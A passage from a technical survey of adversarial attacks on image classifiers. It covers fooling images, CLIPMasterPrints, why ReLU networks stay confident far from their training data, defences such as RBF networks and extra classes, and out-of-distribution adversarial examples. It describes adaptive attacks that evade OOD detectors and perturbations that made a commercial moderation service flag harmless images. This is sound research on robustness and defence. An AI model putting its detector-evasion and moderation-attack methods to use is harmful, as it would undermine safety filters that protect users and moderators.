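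Even the single step is unnecessary if the attacker doesn't care which label the network assigns. One of the same paper's digit classifiers gave some digit more than 50% confidence on 98.35% of 10,000 pure noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those images. Of these errors, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. This makes 99.99% confidence on evolved static less surprising. On digits, the search mostly adds the ability to choose the label.

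Newer networks that match images to text have the same weakness in a different form. CLIP computes one vector from an image and another from a caption, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A perfect score would be 1, but real images with fitting captions only reach about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, suspected that images unlike any natural picture could score higher. They searched for a single image $x$ that matched many captions $c_k$ at once by raising its worst score:

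$$\max_x\;\min_k\; s(x,c_k)$$

An image crafted with 1,000 gradient steps to match the titles of ten famous paintings scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. An image search that ranks by this score would place the crafted image above the Mona Lisa for "Mona Lisa" and above The Scream for "The Scream".

Freiberger and colleagues also ran a black-box version. An evolutionary search over all 338,688 colour values would be infeasible, so they searched the 7,056 numbers from which an image generator's decoder builds a picture. The result scored between 0.32 and 0.38, still higher than the paintings. The search took 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or about 558,000 queries, so a service could prevent it by limiting queries.

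### Whether the images fool other networks

An attacker who can't query the target often might craft the image on a different network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with patterned images. Two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one, but both gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. The digit classifiers gave the same label to fewer images, 46.0%, but both were at least 99% confident on 27.3%.

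Agreement fell to about one image in five between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design. That is far above chance with 1,000 classes, so the two networks must share some of the features that the search exploits. The rate is too low for an attacker who has one attempt, but high enough for one who can submit twenty images and needs only one to work.

Combining networks didn't stop a direct attack either. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of three ImageNet networks and evolved images against the average. Within 4,000 generations, they had fooling images that scored at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

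### Retraining with a class for fooling images

An obvious defence is to add fooling images to the training set under their own label. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterned images against a network, trained a new network with those images as an extra class, then evolved more images against the new network.

This failed on digits, even after the cycle had produced fifteen networks. By then the extra class made up about a quarter of the training images. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network, which might have looked like progress, and was 76.1% for the seventh, but it was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

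On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with fooling images as an extra class cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining worked only when the extra class was about seven times as large as an ordinary one. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. When they gave the retrained network 70 recognisable CPPN images from Picbreeder, it labelled 45 of them as fooling images. It had therefore learned to detect the general style of CPPN images, whether or not a person could recognise them.

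The ImageNet result is therefore a weak defence. It makes attacks harder if the attacker keeps using the same kind of pattern, but the experiment didn't test the new network on static or on images made by gradient ascent. Changing the method can be enough to get past this kind of training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, and one gradient step from the noise still fooled it.

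### Why confidence survives far from the training data

Nguyen and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for this confidence. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part its training examples occupy. An input inside that region and far from its boundary gets high confidence even if nothing like it was in the training set.

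Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for a large family of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs $\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and each logit has a single formula of this kind within each region.

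Write $v_k$ for the weights of class $k$ in a region and $a_k$ for its constant. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a factor $\alpha>0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon,$$

and the confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The proof follows the input as $\alpha$ increases:

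1. The point $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin in a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so from some point on the line stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$. Plotted against $\alpha$, it is a straight line with slope $v_k\cdot x$.
3. Except for a vanishingly small set of inputs, one class has the steepest slope. Its lead over every other class grows without limit, and since the softmax depends only on differences between logits, its probability approaches 1.

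Suppose a two-class network has logits of $3\alpha+1$ and $2\alpha+1$ along some line. The gap between them equals the scale factor $\alpha$, so the confidence is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}$$

The network labels the original input, at $\alpha=1$, with 73.1% confidence. Scaling up the input, with no other change, raises the confidence to 88.1% at $\alpha=2$, 99.3% at $\alpha=5$, and 99.995% at $\alpha=10$.

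This argument still holds after some common repairs. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant to make the network less confident. If the constant is 10, the attacker in the example needs a factor of 50 instead of 5. A "none of these" class, like the one in the retraining experiment, adds another straight line, which might not be the steepest. The theorem also applies to networks trained to be less confident on noise, as long as they are still made of ReLUs.

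Pixel values are bounded, so images can't be scaled up without limit. Scaling a mid-grey pixel by 5, for example, gives a value 2.5 times that of white, which is outside the valid range. To test how much protection this limit gives, Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise until ordinarily trained networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. They then moved any out-of-range values back into the valid range. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of these images on MNIST and 99.9% on CIFAR-10.

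Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its colour values above the maximum, so after clipping the picture is mostly white with dark and coloured specks. The theorem doesn't predict what a network will do with such a picture. The high confidence is an experimental result, and a tester has to measure it for each network. The theorem applies more directly to inputs whose values have no natural upper limit.

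### Architectures whose confidence falls with distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves quite differently. It compares an input with stored examples $x_l$, and each comparison contributes less as the distance grows:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

Here $\alpha_{kl}$ is how much example $l$ counts towards class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly its influence fades. Far from every example all the logits are close to zero, so with $K$ classes each gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest example satisfies

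$$r^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep all the probabilities between 9% and 11%.

In the noise test of Goodfellow and colleagues, an RBF network made no errors, while even a plain linear classifier failed on 59.8% of the images. But RBF networks generalise poorly, because ordinary variation in a digit can also move it away from the stored examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions, but every one that resisted attack had a high training error. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports that deep RBF networks that can reject an input resisted several small-perturbation attacks with a small loss of accuracy.

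Later work keeps the ordinary network and changes its last layer. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a "none of these" class with a logit that must eventually win. If $G(x)$ is the list of features that the last layer receives, an ordinary logit is a weighted sum of those features, whereas the new one is a weighted sum of their squares:

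$$z_{\text{none}}(x)=w\cdot G(x)^2+b,\qquad \text{every weight in } w \text{ positive}$$

If we add a third class with logit $0.1\alpha^2$ to the two-class example, it has the largest logit once $\alpha$ passes about 30, because its logit grows quadratically while the other two grow linearly. At $\alpha=5$, the three logits are 16, 11 and 2.5, and the network is still 99.3% confident in the first class. The guarantee applies only at large $\alpha$, so an attacker can still use inputs at smaller values.

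Rashid and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by 10,000 and set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary images. Standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of the enlarged noise, while their squared-logit network accepted none. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary "none of these" class accepted an average of 20% over five training runs, with an error margin consistent with one run accepting all the noise and four accepting none. The two methods performed similarly on a mixture of other image collections and noise of normal brightness, which had not been searched for failures. The squared logit accepted 6.0% of these inputs and the ordinary extra class 5.7%. For valid images, the benefit therefore seems to come from training on outside examples, with no measurable gain from the squaring.

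The theorem doesn't apply to many modern networks, including nearly all language models, because they use layer normalisation. This subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so making all the values ten times larger doesn't change the result. Rashid and colleagues note that this keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation doesn't, because once the network is in use, it divides by statistics recorded during training.

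In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained on a squared-error loss keeps the network's expected output bounded for every possible input. If the network has none, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since they also show that some weights fit the training data well but still give unbounded outputs, even with layer normalisation.

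Bounded outputs can still give high confidence. A logit gap of 10 is enough for 99.995% confidence, and these proofs don't guarantee a smaller gap. Layer normalisation rules out one easy way to fool a network, but an attacker can still use gradient ascent.

### Large changes that leave the label alone

The attacks so far choose a label and build an image to fit it. A variant starts from a real image and destroys its content while the network goes on giving the original label. Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the two conditions on an ordinary adversarial example $x'$ of an image $x$:

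$$D(x,x')>\epsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y$$

The distance $D$ must now be at least $\epsilon_l$, and the network must still give the correct label, $y$. In his test on MNIST, five gradient steps were enough to keep the label on over 99% of images after changes of up to 0.9 of the brightness range. He assumed that people would recognise none of the changed images, but didn't test this. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to four ImageNet networks, which kept the label on 43.5% to 94.4% of images, depending on the network and the variant of the attack.

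Borji (2026) revisited the attack in a longer paper, also titled *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, to test the assumption about people. Each step of the attack lowers the loss for the correct label. If the image is then closer to the original than $\epsilon_l$, a projection pushes it back out to that distance, the reverse of the projection in PGD. The largest changes on CIFAR-10 had a length of 16. Spread evenly, that is about 74 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value, compared with the usual small-perturbation limit of 8.

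The attacked network kept the label on essentially every image, with confidence near 100%. This is unsurprising, because the attack was targeted, could change the images almost without limit, and started from images that already had the label. To test the harder question of whether the content had really gone, Borji used a second network of a different design, not involved in the attack, as a stand-in for a human viewer. As a control, he gave this network the same photographs with random Gaussian noise of exactly the same length as the attack's changes. He also ran a pilot with five people, who could answer "cannot tell".

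| Length of the change | 0 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network, attacked images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second network, attacked images | 93% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |
| Second network, Gaussian noise | 93% | 20% | 15% | 14.5% |
| Five people, attacked images | 85% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| Five people, Gaussian noise | 85% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

(The 100% is partly by construction, because Borji discarded the few images that lost their label.)

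At the largest change, the second network scored 48.5%, about half the attacked network's score. Borji argues that lost signal doesn't fully explain the gap, because random noise of the same size, used as a control, hurt the second network more. The human results weaken this argument. People read moderately noisy photographs much better than the second network did, and they found the two kinds of damage about equally bad, so the control may reflect the second network's own weakness to noise.

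The stand-in network also seems to understate the gap. People scored 8% and the stand-in scored 48.5%, perhaps because the two networks share some features that people don't use. The 8% is one correct answer out of twelve, so the exact figure means little, but the fall from 85% is too large to be chance. Borji considers the pilot too small to settle the comparison with noise.

On ImageNet photographs, the control gave the opposite result, and the attack did more damage than noise. With CLIP as the viewer, the attacked images scored 33% at the largest change, while equally noisy images scored 61%. The attacked images resemble model metamers, which researchers synthesise to produce the same internal activations as a natural image.

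Transfer falls steeply as the pictures get more complex, though this is a rough trend at best because the three datasets involved different networks and different sizes of change. A different network kept the original label on about 97% of attacked digits, 36% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 10% of attacked ImageNet photographs, falling to none of the photographs at the largest change. Nie and colleagues had found at most 3.8% on ImageNet. The digits are a doubtful case because they may have fooled the second network or, as Borji believes, may simply still have looked like digits.

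Adversarial training gave no protection against the reversed attack. A network trained this way kept 45% accuracy under PGD, but the reversed attack left its label unchanged every time. Adversarial training covers only small changes to an input, so nothing in it would make the network change its label after larger ones.

### What detectors make of these images

Detectors can miss these images even though they are far from anything in the training set. Borji tested three detectors on CIFAR-10 images attacked against a ResNet-18, setting each threshold to reject 5% of ordinary images. Two of them, one using the network's confidence and the other an energy score computed from all the logits, flagged 0% of the attacked images. This is expected, because the attack raises the correct logit and both scores depend only on the logits.

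The third detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an image's features just before the last layer are from the average for each class, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. It flagged 100% of the attacked images, compared with 70% of photographs of house numbers, a natural kind of OOD input.

Then Borji ran an adaptive attack. The Mahalanobis distance $d$ has a gradient too, so the attacker can add it to the loss $J$ and lower both together:

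$$\min_{x'}\; J(x',y)+\lambda\,d(x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_2\ge\epsilon_l$$

With $\lambda=0.001$, detection fell from 100% to 0%. The network still gave the original label every time, and the change was as large as before. The same images also evaded a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's exact parameters. Only a much heavier penalty made the attack itself less successful. The success rate fell to 77% at $\lambda=0.05$ and 16% at $\lambda=0.1$.

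The original 100% also depended on the network. When Borji attacked a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the Mahalanobis detector caught at most 50% of the images before any adaptation. Another detector, which compares the direction of an image's features with the directions of its nearest training examples' features, caught none of the attacked ResNet-18 images.

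One version of the Mahalanobis detector, which measured spread separately for each class, at first seemed to withstand the adaptive attack completely. But Borji had set the threshold on the same images he used to fit the detector, and it rejected 77% of new ordinary images. Once he corrected the threshold, the attack evaded this version too.

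## Perturbing an input that is already outside the training data

An attacker who builds a fooling image can change the starting image as much as needed. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) allowed only small changes. They took an image of something the network had never learned, or an image of pure noise, and altered it slightly until the network gave it a label they had chosen. They tested whether training a network to resist small changes to ordinary images also protects it from small changes to these other images.

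### The attack and its two losses

Let $x$ be an OOD input and $T$ the label the attacker wants. An OOD adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta)=T, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

A photograph of a mushroom, altered so that a CIFAR-10 network classifies it as an airplane, would be an out-of-distribution adversarial example. Sehwag and colleagues' definition doesn't limit the size of the alteration to $\varepsilon$, but nearly all their experiments do.

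Unaltered OOD images make poor attacks because the attacker can't choose the label and the network's confidence is usually low. On 1,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave no class an average probability above 29%. After Sehwag and colleagues perturbed the pictures to target a class, the network gave that class an average probability of at least 99%, whichever of the ten classes they chose.

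The search is targeted PGD, starting from $x$ and running for 100 to 1,000 steps. It lowers one of two losses. The first is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_T$, which falls as the target's probability rises. The second works on the logits directly:

$$\ell(x,T)=\max\left(\max_{i\ne T} z_i - z_T,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit. If the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, and the target is truck, the loss is 3. It reaches zero when truck's logit equals cat's. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the attack continues after that. With $\kappa=5$, it stops when truck's logit is 5 above the next highest, which gives a confidence of about 99% if the other two logits haven't changed.

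Cross-entropy usually worked slightly better than the logit loss. But against one hardened network, attacks starting from ImageNet pictures succeeded 28.4% of the time with the logit loss and 23.4% with cross-entropy, so a tester should run both.

### Why keep a limit at all

Perturbations are usually limited to a small size so that the altered image keeps its original label. That reason doesn't apply to static, which has no label, but Sehwag and colleagues give two other reasons for a small limit.

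There are two reasons to limit the size of a perturbation even when the starting input is already outside the training data. The first applies only to pictures with content. Someone who wants a moderation system to flag harmless pictures gains nothing if the alteration makes them objectionable, so the attacker has to preserve what the picture shows. The second is that, with a fixed limit on the size of the change, a tester can use the success rate to estimate how often an input that fools the network lies close to an arbitrary starting point, and can compare that rate across starting points and networks.

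Only the second reason applies to noise. An attacker who can submit any input need not keep changes within 8 brightness levels, and Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that attacks would succeed more often without that limit. Their noise results therefore understate what such an attacker could do.

### What happened on hardened networks

The study used eleven networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Each training set had five OOD sources: the other two training sets, the VOC12 photograph collection, 10,000 photographs from the internet, and Gaussian noise with a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels. Sehwag and colleagues made sure that the OOD pictures shared no labels with the training data.

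The attack succeeded 100% of the time on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, whether it started from ordinary or OOD images. The starting image made a difference on two hardened networks, one trained adversarially with a budget of 8 and the other with provable training. Provable training computes an outer bound on the network's possible outputs for any input change within a limit, then trains the network to keep the worst loss within that bound low.

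The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target label, with a budget of 8 and the cross-entropy loss. The target was either a random label other than the network's current one or the label with the lowest predicted probability.

| Starting images | Adversarial training, random label | Adversarial training, least likely label | Provable training, random label | Provable training, least likely label |
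|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ordinary) | 22.9% | 5.1% | 15.1% | 0.4% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 23.4% | 0.8% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% | 19.8% | 0.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% | 29.1% | 0% |

When the target label was chosen at random, attacks that started from noise succeeded nearly four times as often as those that started from ordinary images against the adversarially trained network, and about twice as often against the provably trained one. Success rates for unfamiliar photographs fell between those for noise and ordinary images. MNIST digits were harder to attack than ordinary images, and Sehwag and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the digits' peculiar structure.

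Starting from an input outside the training distribution doesn't always help an attacker. On an ImageNet network with a defence already known to fail, the attack succeeded on essentially all ordinary images but only 48.5% of noise images.

### Why the training did not carry over

In the Gaussian noise, neighbouring colour values typically differ by about 56 levels. Changing each value in a normal photograph by at most 8 levels cannot produce such noise, so noise images lie outside the small neighbourhoods that adversarial training covers. The training moves decision boundaries away from photographs of cats and trucks, but a boundary can still pass right beside a noise image.

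The provably trained network raises a harder question, because it came with a certified guarantee. For a test set of $n$ images, the guarantee has the form

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }f(x_i+\delta)\ne y_i\,\right]\;\le\; B$$

The bracket is 1 for each image that some permitted change could push to a wrong label, and $B$ is the proven upper bound on the fraction of such images. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), which introduced the method, reports a $B$ of 5.8% for MNIST. The sum includes only test digits, so a network can satisfy the bound even if a tiny change to any noise image would flip its predicted label.

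The CIFAR-10 figures don't test this guarantee, because Sehwag and colleagues trained the network for a budget of 2 and attacked it with a budget of 8. They used the smaller budget because training for 8 left an accuracy of only 27.1%. The proof therefore doesn't cover even the attack's 15.1% success rate on ordinary images.

Their digit network is a much better test because the training and the attack both used a budget of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of digits, well within the proven bound, but on 72.1% of ImageNet pictures and 79.0% of noise images. Against an adversarially trained digit network, it succeeded on 1.5% of digits and 100% of noise images.

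### Is 87.9% against 22.9% a fair comparison?

Poor generalisation of adversarial training explains only part of the advantage an attack gains by starting from noise instead of an ordinary image. An attack on a photograph of a cat has to overcome the evidence for "cat" in the image. The adversarially trained network's average confidence was 93% on ordinary images but only 52% on noise. In a two-class network, these correspond to logit leads of about 2.6 and 0.08. An attack from noise therefore begins almost at the decision boundary, and would have some advantage however well the training had generalised.

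The unfamiliar photographs are a better comparison than noise because they have content and the network gave them about 75% confidence. Attacks that started from them still succeeded about twice as often as attacks that started from ordinary images, which is more convincing evidence of a gap in the training than the fourfold difference for noise.

Success also depended heavily on the target label. When the target was the least likely label instead of a random one, success from noise fell from 87.9% to 7.1%, close to the 5.1% for ordinary images. One explanation is that the network responds to all the noise images in much the same way, so the same class is least likely for nearly all of them. A random choice among nine labels picks that class one time in nine, so an attack that always reached the other eight and never reached that one would succeed 88.9% of the time, close to what Sehwag and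 colleagues measured. If that explanation is right, testing thousands of noise images provides little more information than testing one. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16 was enough for the attack to reach the least likely label from every noise image, compared with 48.6% of ordinary ones.

An attack that makes a network label a cat as a truck replaces a right answer with a wrong one, but noise has no right answer, and the network was already giving it some label before the attack. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial sample as one that an ideal observer would still assign to its original class, a condition noise can't meet. By perturbing noise, the attacker gains control of the label and sometimes raises the network's confidence. In the successful attacks, confidence rose from 52% to 86%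 on the adversarially trained network, but only from 31% to 32% on the provably trained one, where a modest confidence threshold would therefore reject most of the successes.

Targeted success rates also make the network look more robust on ordinary images than it is. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues hardened in the same way kept only 45.8% accuracy under PGD when any wrong label counted as a success. An attacker who only wants errors can therefore cause them on far more than 22.9% of ordinary images.

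### Getting past detectors

A high-confidence OOD adversarial example should evade any detector that relies on confidence, even if the attacker ignores the detector. Sehwag and colleagues tested two such detectors on CIFAR-10 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. The first, ODIN, uses temperature scaling and slightly changes each input to raise the network's confidence, which separates ordinary from OOD inputs better than raw confidence does. The second, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns to give equal probabilities to all classes for synthetic images near the edge of the training data.

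| Starting images | ODIN missed, budget 8 | ODIN missed, budget 16 | Calibrated classifier missed, budget 8 | Calibrated classifier missed, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

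ODIN had detected more than 78% of the unaltered images from each source. Its success against the attack that started from noise depended on the network. With a different network design, that attack evaded ODIN nearly every time.

The calibrated classifier may seem more robust only because the attack was weak. The attack's success rate levelled off near 47% even with no limit on the change, although an unlimited change could turn the input into a real photograph of a CIFAR-10 class, which the classifier would usually accept. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the search too little information. If so, a better attack might succeed much more often.

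Starting from an OOD image can make an attack less likely to succeed when the detector measures something other than confidence. MagNet, for example, compares an image with its reconstruction by a network trained on ordinary data. On MNIST, with an attack that took MagNet into account, 32.3% of altered digits passed the detector and received the attacker's chosen label, compared with at most 1.2% of altered images from any OOD source. The OOD images had reconstruction errors around ten times the detection threshold. On CIFAR-10, MagNet offered no such protection, and attacks that started from internet photographs succeeded 97.3% of the time.

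### Content moderation and traffic signs

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which returned scores for "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. They had no access to its weights, so they estimated gradients from these scores. They started from 30 harmless images (digits, pictures of clothing and noise), all of which the service classified as safe. The attack altered every image so that the service assigned it to each of the four objectionable classes in turn, with an average confidence of 70% after about 3,000 queries. Someone could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms. The sample was small, and a limit on queries would have made the attack much harder, but the test shows that the problem extended beyond research networks.

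*Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this kind of attack on a traffic-sign recognition system. The system looked for circular shapes in video, passed each one to a classifier trained only on traffic signs, and discarded low-confidence results. It would normally discard a round company logo, because the classifier's label for the logo kept changing and its confidence stayed low. The researchers altered logos, and coloured in blank round signs, so that the classifier labelled them as a particular traffic sign. They optimised these images over many random changes of angle, brightness and size so that the attack would still work after printing and filming.

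In a slow drive past the printed signs, the custom signs produced the intended label in 95.24% of the frames where the system detected them, compared with 56.60% for the logos. The abstract's "in excess of 95%" therefore doesn't hold for the logos on the road, and each figure comes from two printed samples. The attack could change the custom signs without limit, which probably explains much of the difference.

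*bAdvertisement* (2022) later showed a commercial driver-assistance camera failing on an input made without any optimisation. Researchers changed a number in a printed lottery advertisement from 35 to 30, and the camera read it as a speed limit. A printed "30" looks like part of a speed-limit sign, so the camera failed to use context, which is a milder failure than detecting a stop sign in a pattern of colours.

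### Training a "none of these" class on attacked images

Nguyen and colleagues had added a class for fooling images, and on digits new fooling images soon defeated it. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gave a digit classifier an outlier class trained on one kind of adversarial example, and found that it also resisted another kind. Sehwag and colleagues combined the extra class with adversarial training. During training they attacked both ordinary and OOD images, and taught the network to give the ordinary ones their correct label $y$ and the OOD ones the background label $b$:

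$$\alpha\,\tilde L(x_{\text{in}},y)+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde L(x_{\text{OOD}},b)$$

Here $\tilde L$ is the adversarial training loss and $\alpha$ balances the two goals. They used 5,000 images from one OOD source, then attacked the network from all of them. An attack counted as successful only if the network predicted the chosen CIFAR-10 label rather than the background class.

| OOD images used in training | Attack from ImageNet | Attack from VOC12 | Attack from internet photographs | Attack from noise |
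|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST digits | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| All four | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

Training on ImageNet pictures stopped every attack that started from noise, which the network had never seen in training, but was far less effective against attacks that started from other photographs. Training on the internet photographs gave almost perfect protection against attacks that started from the same collection and practically none against those that started from VOC12. The network may have learned a quirk of how the internet photographs look when shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

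The training lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1 percentage point with one source and 3.1 points with all four. But the protection weakened quickly when attacks exceeded the perturbation budget used in training. At a budget of 16, 84.8% of attacks starting from VOC12 images succeeded against the network trained on ImageNet pictures, and 80.2% succeeded against the one trained on all four sources. Attacks starting from noise, which had never succeeded against the four-source network at a budget of 8, succeeded 51.4% of the time at 16. Sehwag and colleagues say that robustness against all OOD inputs remains the main challenge.

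### Few tests on newer networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of ordinary images, unfamiliar photographs and noise on today's most robust networks. The closest replications are from 2020.

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) attacked the classifier and the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector together in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. Across six detectors, attacks that started from photographs had success rates mostly above 90%, but two of the detectors stopped every attack that started from noise. Adversarial training made the attacks harder, but it also made unaltered OOD images harder to detect. For example, the share of ImageNet images that the ODIN detector missed rose from 24.7% to 72.8%. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) found a similar loss of detection in ImageNet networks that had been strongly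 hardened against attacks.

The best independent evidence comes from Augustin and colleagues, who altered OOD images to raise a CIFAR-10 network's confidence in any class. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ordinary one (0.5 is chance). The attack lowered one adversarially trained network's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.57. When they also trained a network to give every class equal probability on attacked OOD images, the AUROC fell only from 0.95 to 0.84 on image collections they had not used for that training. This training improved the network's robustness to ordinary adversarial examples too.

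Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic. Based on newer RobustBench networks, they argue that adversarial training also makes a network's uncertainty harder to manipulate, without any special defence. However, their OOD test used MNIST digits, which had given Sehwag and colleagues the least success as starting images for attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The test is therefore lenient and doesn't contradict the results for photographs and noise.

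The attack also works on image-text networks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes attacks on CLIP that start from a picture or from noise and raise the match with a chosen caption. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, however, so it is much less clear which starting images count as outside its training data. Most other follow-up work attacks a detector's score rather than aiming for a particular label, as in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

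## Searching realistic scenes for the pose, lighting or layout that causes failure

Image classifiers often fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side, although people can. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found this in *Strike (with) a Pose* by rendering road vehicles from unusual angles. Unlike television static or an altered logo, an overturned bus has a correct label, so a wrong answer is plainly an error. An overturned bus can also appear on a road without any attacker.

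To find such failures, an attacker searches over the settings of a scene instead of over pixels. Let $w$ be a list of settings, $W$ the range they may take, $R(w)$ the resulting picture and $y$ the correct label. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{w\in W}\; L\big(f(R(w)),\,y\big)$$

Nearly all the methods below follow the same steps:

1. Choose the settings to vary, such as three angles and three coordinates for an object, and set a range for each.
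2. Make the picture, either with 3D graphics software (a renderer) or with a network that generates images.
3. Run the target network on the picture and score how badly it fails.
4. Change the settings to raise the score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. Check that people still recognise the object in the worst pictures.

An object's pose is described by only six numbers, compared with many thousands of colour values for an image, so random sampling can compete with even a clever search. Testers also need random sampling as a baseline, because if random poses cause nearly as many failures as those found by searching, the network is weak across the whole range of poses and the search has added little.

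### Strange poses of familiar objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 digital 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class. They first rendered the objects from ordinary angles. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, labelled 83.23% of these renderings correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. Rendering alone therefore did not confuse the network, at least for these objects, which the researchers had chosen partly because they did well on this check.

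They then placed each object at random angles and positions against a plain background. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of the pictures correctly, hence the paper's headline claim that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. Changing the lighting from bright to dark made little difference.

The 97% figure gives every pose equal weight, however rare or awkward. Correct answers clustered at close range, so distant poses, in which the object is small, lower the overall accuracy. Alcorn and colleagues consider naming an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The network's median confidence was 21% for wrong answers and 41% for right ones. But errors with at least 70% confidence occurred throughout the range of poses and covered 797 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

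Their test of small movements is more worrying, because the network failed after changes too small to make a bus hard to recognise. They took poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or 10° of yaw. A sideways shift of two pixels was also enough.

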